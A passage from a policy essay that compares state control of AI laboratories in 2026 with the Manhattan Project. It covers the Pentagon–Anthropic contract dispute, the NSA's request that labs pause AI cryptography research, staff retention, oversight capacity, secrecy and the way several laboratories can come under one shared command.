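Instead, the Pentagon took away business, much as the WPB cut off metal to companies that broke its rules. This was a weaker threat to Anthropic than to a wartime manufacturer, which could not work without metal. The canceled contract was worth an estimated $200 million, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue of about $33 billion. The label put more at stake than the contract. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars from other cancellations. Still,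 Anthropic was in a similar position to Henry Ford, who could turn down the engine order in 1940 because he had civilian customers.

The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Hours before the war began, OpenAI reportedly reached an agreement without the limits Anthropic had wanted. A government that only needs a capable model can therefore turn to another company if one refuses. But a state AI project built around a particular laboratory would need that laboratory's consent, because OpenAI could not supply what Anthropic's researchers know.

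DuPont had bargained hard too, but over its liability and its right to leave. It claimed no say in how the Army would use the plutonium. A bomb material has few uses, while a general AI model can do thousands of tasks, and its maker influences how it does each one. Disputes over use are therefore likely to be more common with AI companies than they were with wartime contractors.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

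Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and military secrets with mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic openly published better attacks on two encryption methods, including a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither attack threatened systems in use.

Around the same time, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google were privately telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, that they were progressing much faster than they had expected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption in everyday use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause. Intelligence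 officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cited two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused. One of the two people said that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google had nearly stopped its research in November.

On December 2 the government warned the public that some encryption was weaker than experts had believed and urged a faster move to newer methods. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the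 exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

The companies' statement neither announced nor denied a pause. It endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is compatible with the Reuters account, because a company can comply with a request while publicly arguing against the idea behind it. The evidence that the NSA made the request is better than the evidence of what each company did. VandeHei could not establish that all of them had paused.

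The laboratories were much more cooperative here than Anthropic had been with the Pentagon. Code-breaking discoveries earn them little money, and their leaders shared some of the government's concern. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide how companies conducted such work and who saw the results. The earlier dispute may also have encouraged the companies to cooperate by showing them what could happen if they refused a national security demand, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

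The NSA has since proposed that the companies require American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit customers' ability to find weaknesses, and give the agency the first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. It is unclear whether existing secrecy law would authorize them, because the companies paid for the research themselves.

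### Whether key staff will stay

The government can no longer use the draft to hold people in their jobs, and California law lets AI researchers move to a rival at will. According to jhallard, a handful of people can make the difference between a leading laboratory and an average one, and many of them are already rich enough to leave on principle. Anthropic began when senior employees left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. Hiring a replacement team is also hard. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up with the leading American laboratories by early 2026.

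The blogger describes an imaginary case in which the government makes a laboratory retrain its model to remove safeguards. The staff do it, but take twice the usual time. Three or four senior people then resign, their teams need new leaders, and other projects slow down. Eventually the government controls a company that has fallen behind. The scenario is plausible, but there was only a little evidence for it in 2026. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. Some of them evidently cared about the issue, but signing a brief is much easier than resigning.

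The scenario also assumes that people can move to a laboratory the government does not direct. If the government directed all the major American companies on similar terms, a researcher who objected would have to move abroad, join a smaller company or leave the field. A crisis might also change people's minds, as the fear of a German bomb did in 1942.

Foreign staff would be a more immediate problem. One of Reuters' sources said the NSA's proposed clearance rule could cut some non-American cryptographers off from their own work. The NSA could make exceptions for people it badly needed, as the Manhattan District did, but AI companies employ experts around the world.

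### Whether officials can judge the work

Groves, an engineer, did not need to understand reactor physics because the government employed scientists who could check what DuPont told him. An AI program would need similar experts outside the companies it directed. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. He reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

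The government is unusually well placed to judge work in cryptography, because the NSA employs expert code breakers who can test a claimed weakness by exploiting it. Officials would find it harder to judge whether an AI laboratory had put its best people on a government project, or whether a disappointing training run was bad luck. The Army could weigh the plutonium Hanford delivered, but AI benchmarks measure a model's abilities imperfectly.

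A pause is even harder to check than a delivery, because an inspector would have to establish that nobody in a company was running a certain kind of experiment. The Manhattan District's representative at Duriron could see which valves the factory was making, whereas a resident inspector at an AI laboratory might have to follow thousands of experiments, many of them run by AI models. The inspector could use AI to help, but the best models for the job would come from the companies under inspection.

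### Secrecy for a product on public sale

Nobody outside the government could buy plutonium, but anyone can pay to use Claude or ChatGPT, so customers and foreign rivals can see roughly what the released models can do. Companies can still hide much, including their model weights, training methods and unreleased models. They can also sell a model that refuses certain tasks, as Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to do with code-breaking.

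VandeHei's account suggests that such secrecy can last for months. The companies and the government began private talks in the summer, and the public learned of them around the beginning of December. In the resulting compromise, the government announced that the encryption had weaknesses so that companies could replace it, and the laboratories withheld the methods so that attackers could not use them.

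The wartime project could hope to keep its methods from Germany for years. A mathematical discovery may not stay secret as long, because another researcher can find it independently, as two American companies had just done. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

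His objection is strong against a permanent ban, but a short delay might still be useful. By some estimates, Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done earlier, so a 90-day delay would protect some of those systems but probably not all. It would also hurt defenders, because researchers who have stopped looking for weaknesses cannot warn anyone about the next one. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

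### Whether rivals will pool their results

A state project would gain a lot by combining what the laboratories know. Suppose one laboratory has a method that cuts the computing power needed to train a model by a third, and a rival has a different method that saves just as much. If each method still saves a third when the two are combined, a project with both needs 4/9 of the original computing power, while each laboratory needs 2/3. With the same number of chips, the project could do one and a half times as much training as either laboratory.

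The Manhattan District arranged for its contractors to share their work on the K-25 barrier. They gave up little by sharing, since few of them expected to sell bomb material after the war. An AI laboratory that shared its training methods would give its main advantage to its main competitor.

Laboratories do cooperate when they have to give up less. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Each company learned something about the other's product without learning how the other had made it. Their joint statement on cryptography shows no closer cooperation, since they did not say they had shared their methods with each other.

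The law would help only a little, because agreements between competitors under the Defense Production Act are voluntary and the President no longer has a general power to requisition property. The government might find it easier to collect results than to make rivals exchange them. If the NSA saw every important cryptographic finding first, it would know more than any single company, even if the companies shared nothing with one another.

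### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Comparisons between AI and the bomb have become common in Washington. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy.

She accepts the analogy only as a way to draw attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon kills people directly once the president gives the order, while a released model does its damage later, through people who use it to attack computer networks or design biological weapons. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to selling a powerful general tool to the public and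 then continuing to improve it.

In 2024, a commission proposed to Congress an AI Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons, by contrast, thinks the government needs time and space to deal with the technology's many dangers. A program built to finish first would tend to use up that time, and finishing first would not protect the country from misuse of models that companies had already released.

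Another difference is that the wartime project had a clear end. It delivered two kinds of bomb, and Japan surrendered. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a state project would have to keep several companies cooperating indefinitely. DuPont agreed to cooperate for one war and left in 1946.

These are good objections to treating AI as a weapon that one country can build and lock away, but they are weaker against using the Manhattan Project as a guide to contracting. The government also used cost-plus contracts, priority ratings and indemnities with aircraft factories and synthetic rubber plants, whose products had little in common with the bomb. The terms on which DuPont agreed to work can therefore be informative even if AI is not comparable to nuclear weapons.

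### Control without a takeover

Much of what the government has done so far fits the forecast of "soft nationalization". It restricts chip exports, tests models before their release and holds some of them back. It has also dropped a supplier over a contract term and persuaded companies to pause research. None of these actions required the government to buy shares.

Governments have good reasons to make requests of private laboratories instead of taking them over. Private investors pay for the laboratories' research, and a takeover would move much of that cost to taxpayers. Buying the companies would require money from Congress, and seizing them without its permission would probably be illegal under the steel seizure ruling. An agency can make a request by phone and withdraw it just as easily.

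jhallard describes how control could still lead to ownership. Investors might value a laboratory less if they thought the government could take its technology. The laboratory would then struggle to raise money for the computing power it had already promised to buy, and the government might have to rescue it in return for seats on its board. One venture capital firm did abandon an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. But the company's shares now trade on the stock exchange, so losing a fight with the Pentagon did not shut it out of the capital markets.

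### Separate owners, one command

Having several competing AI laboratories keeps any single owner from controlling the technology, but how much this protects against concentrated power depends on what the government wants from the laboratories. A government that wants to use AI in a way that most companies oppose needs only one willing supplier. If four laboratories each decided independently, with an even chance of refusing, the chance that all four refused would be 1 in 16. Competition for government business could make each laboratory less likely to refuse.

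Separate owners are a better safeguard when the government wants to stop something, because then it needs every company to agree. If each of the four companies independently had an even chance of agreeing, all four would agree only 1 time in 16. But the companies do not decide independently, since they face the same agency and the same threats. Reuters' sources said that all three companies that received the cryptography request complied.

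A shared authority can make several separately owned companies behave much like one. If the same officials see important discoveries first, decide which models the companies may release and write the contract terms, each board chooses only among the options those officials leave open. Each company still keeps its profits and picks its managers, as Union Carbide did while it ran K-25. Counting the companies would then overstate how many people were making the important decisions. President Trump has put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force", and Clayton also oversees the NSA.

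This kind of control is also harder to see than ownership. Congress would have to debate buying a laboratory, but the government can make a private request without a vote. VandeHei compares the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. Groves was similarly free from scrutiny.

Leaving the decisions to the companies would still concentrate power in unelected people such as Altman and Amodei. AFPI reasonably argues that voters can hold officials responsible for a war, but voters can only judge decisions they know about. Even AFPI's lawyer agreed with Judge Lin that national security should not end court review. The appeals court in Washington did review the Pentagon's label, but the majority left it to the President and the Secretary to weigh the risks.

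Needing many workers also limits whoever directs a project, because enough of them can refuse to do the work. The Manhattan Project employed more than 20 times as many people at its peak as Anthropic did in September 2026, when it had about 5,300 employees. Laboratories may need fewer people for each project as their models do more of the research. A government directing a laboratory would then need fewer people to cooperate and could rely more on chips and electricity.
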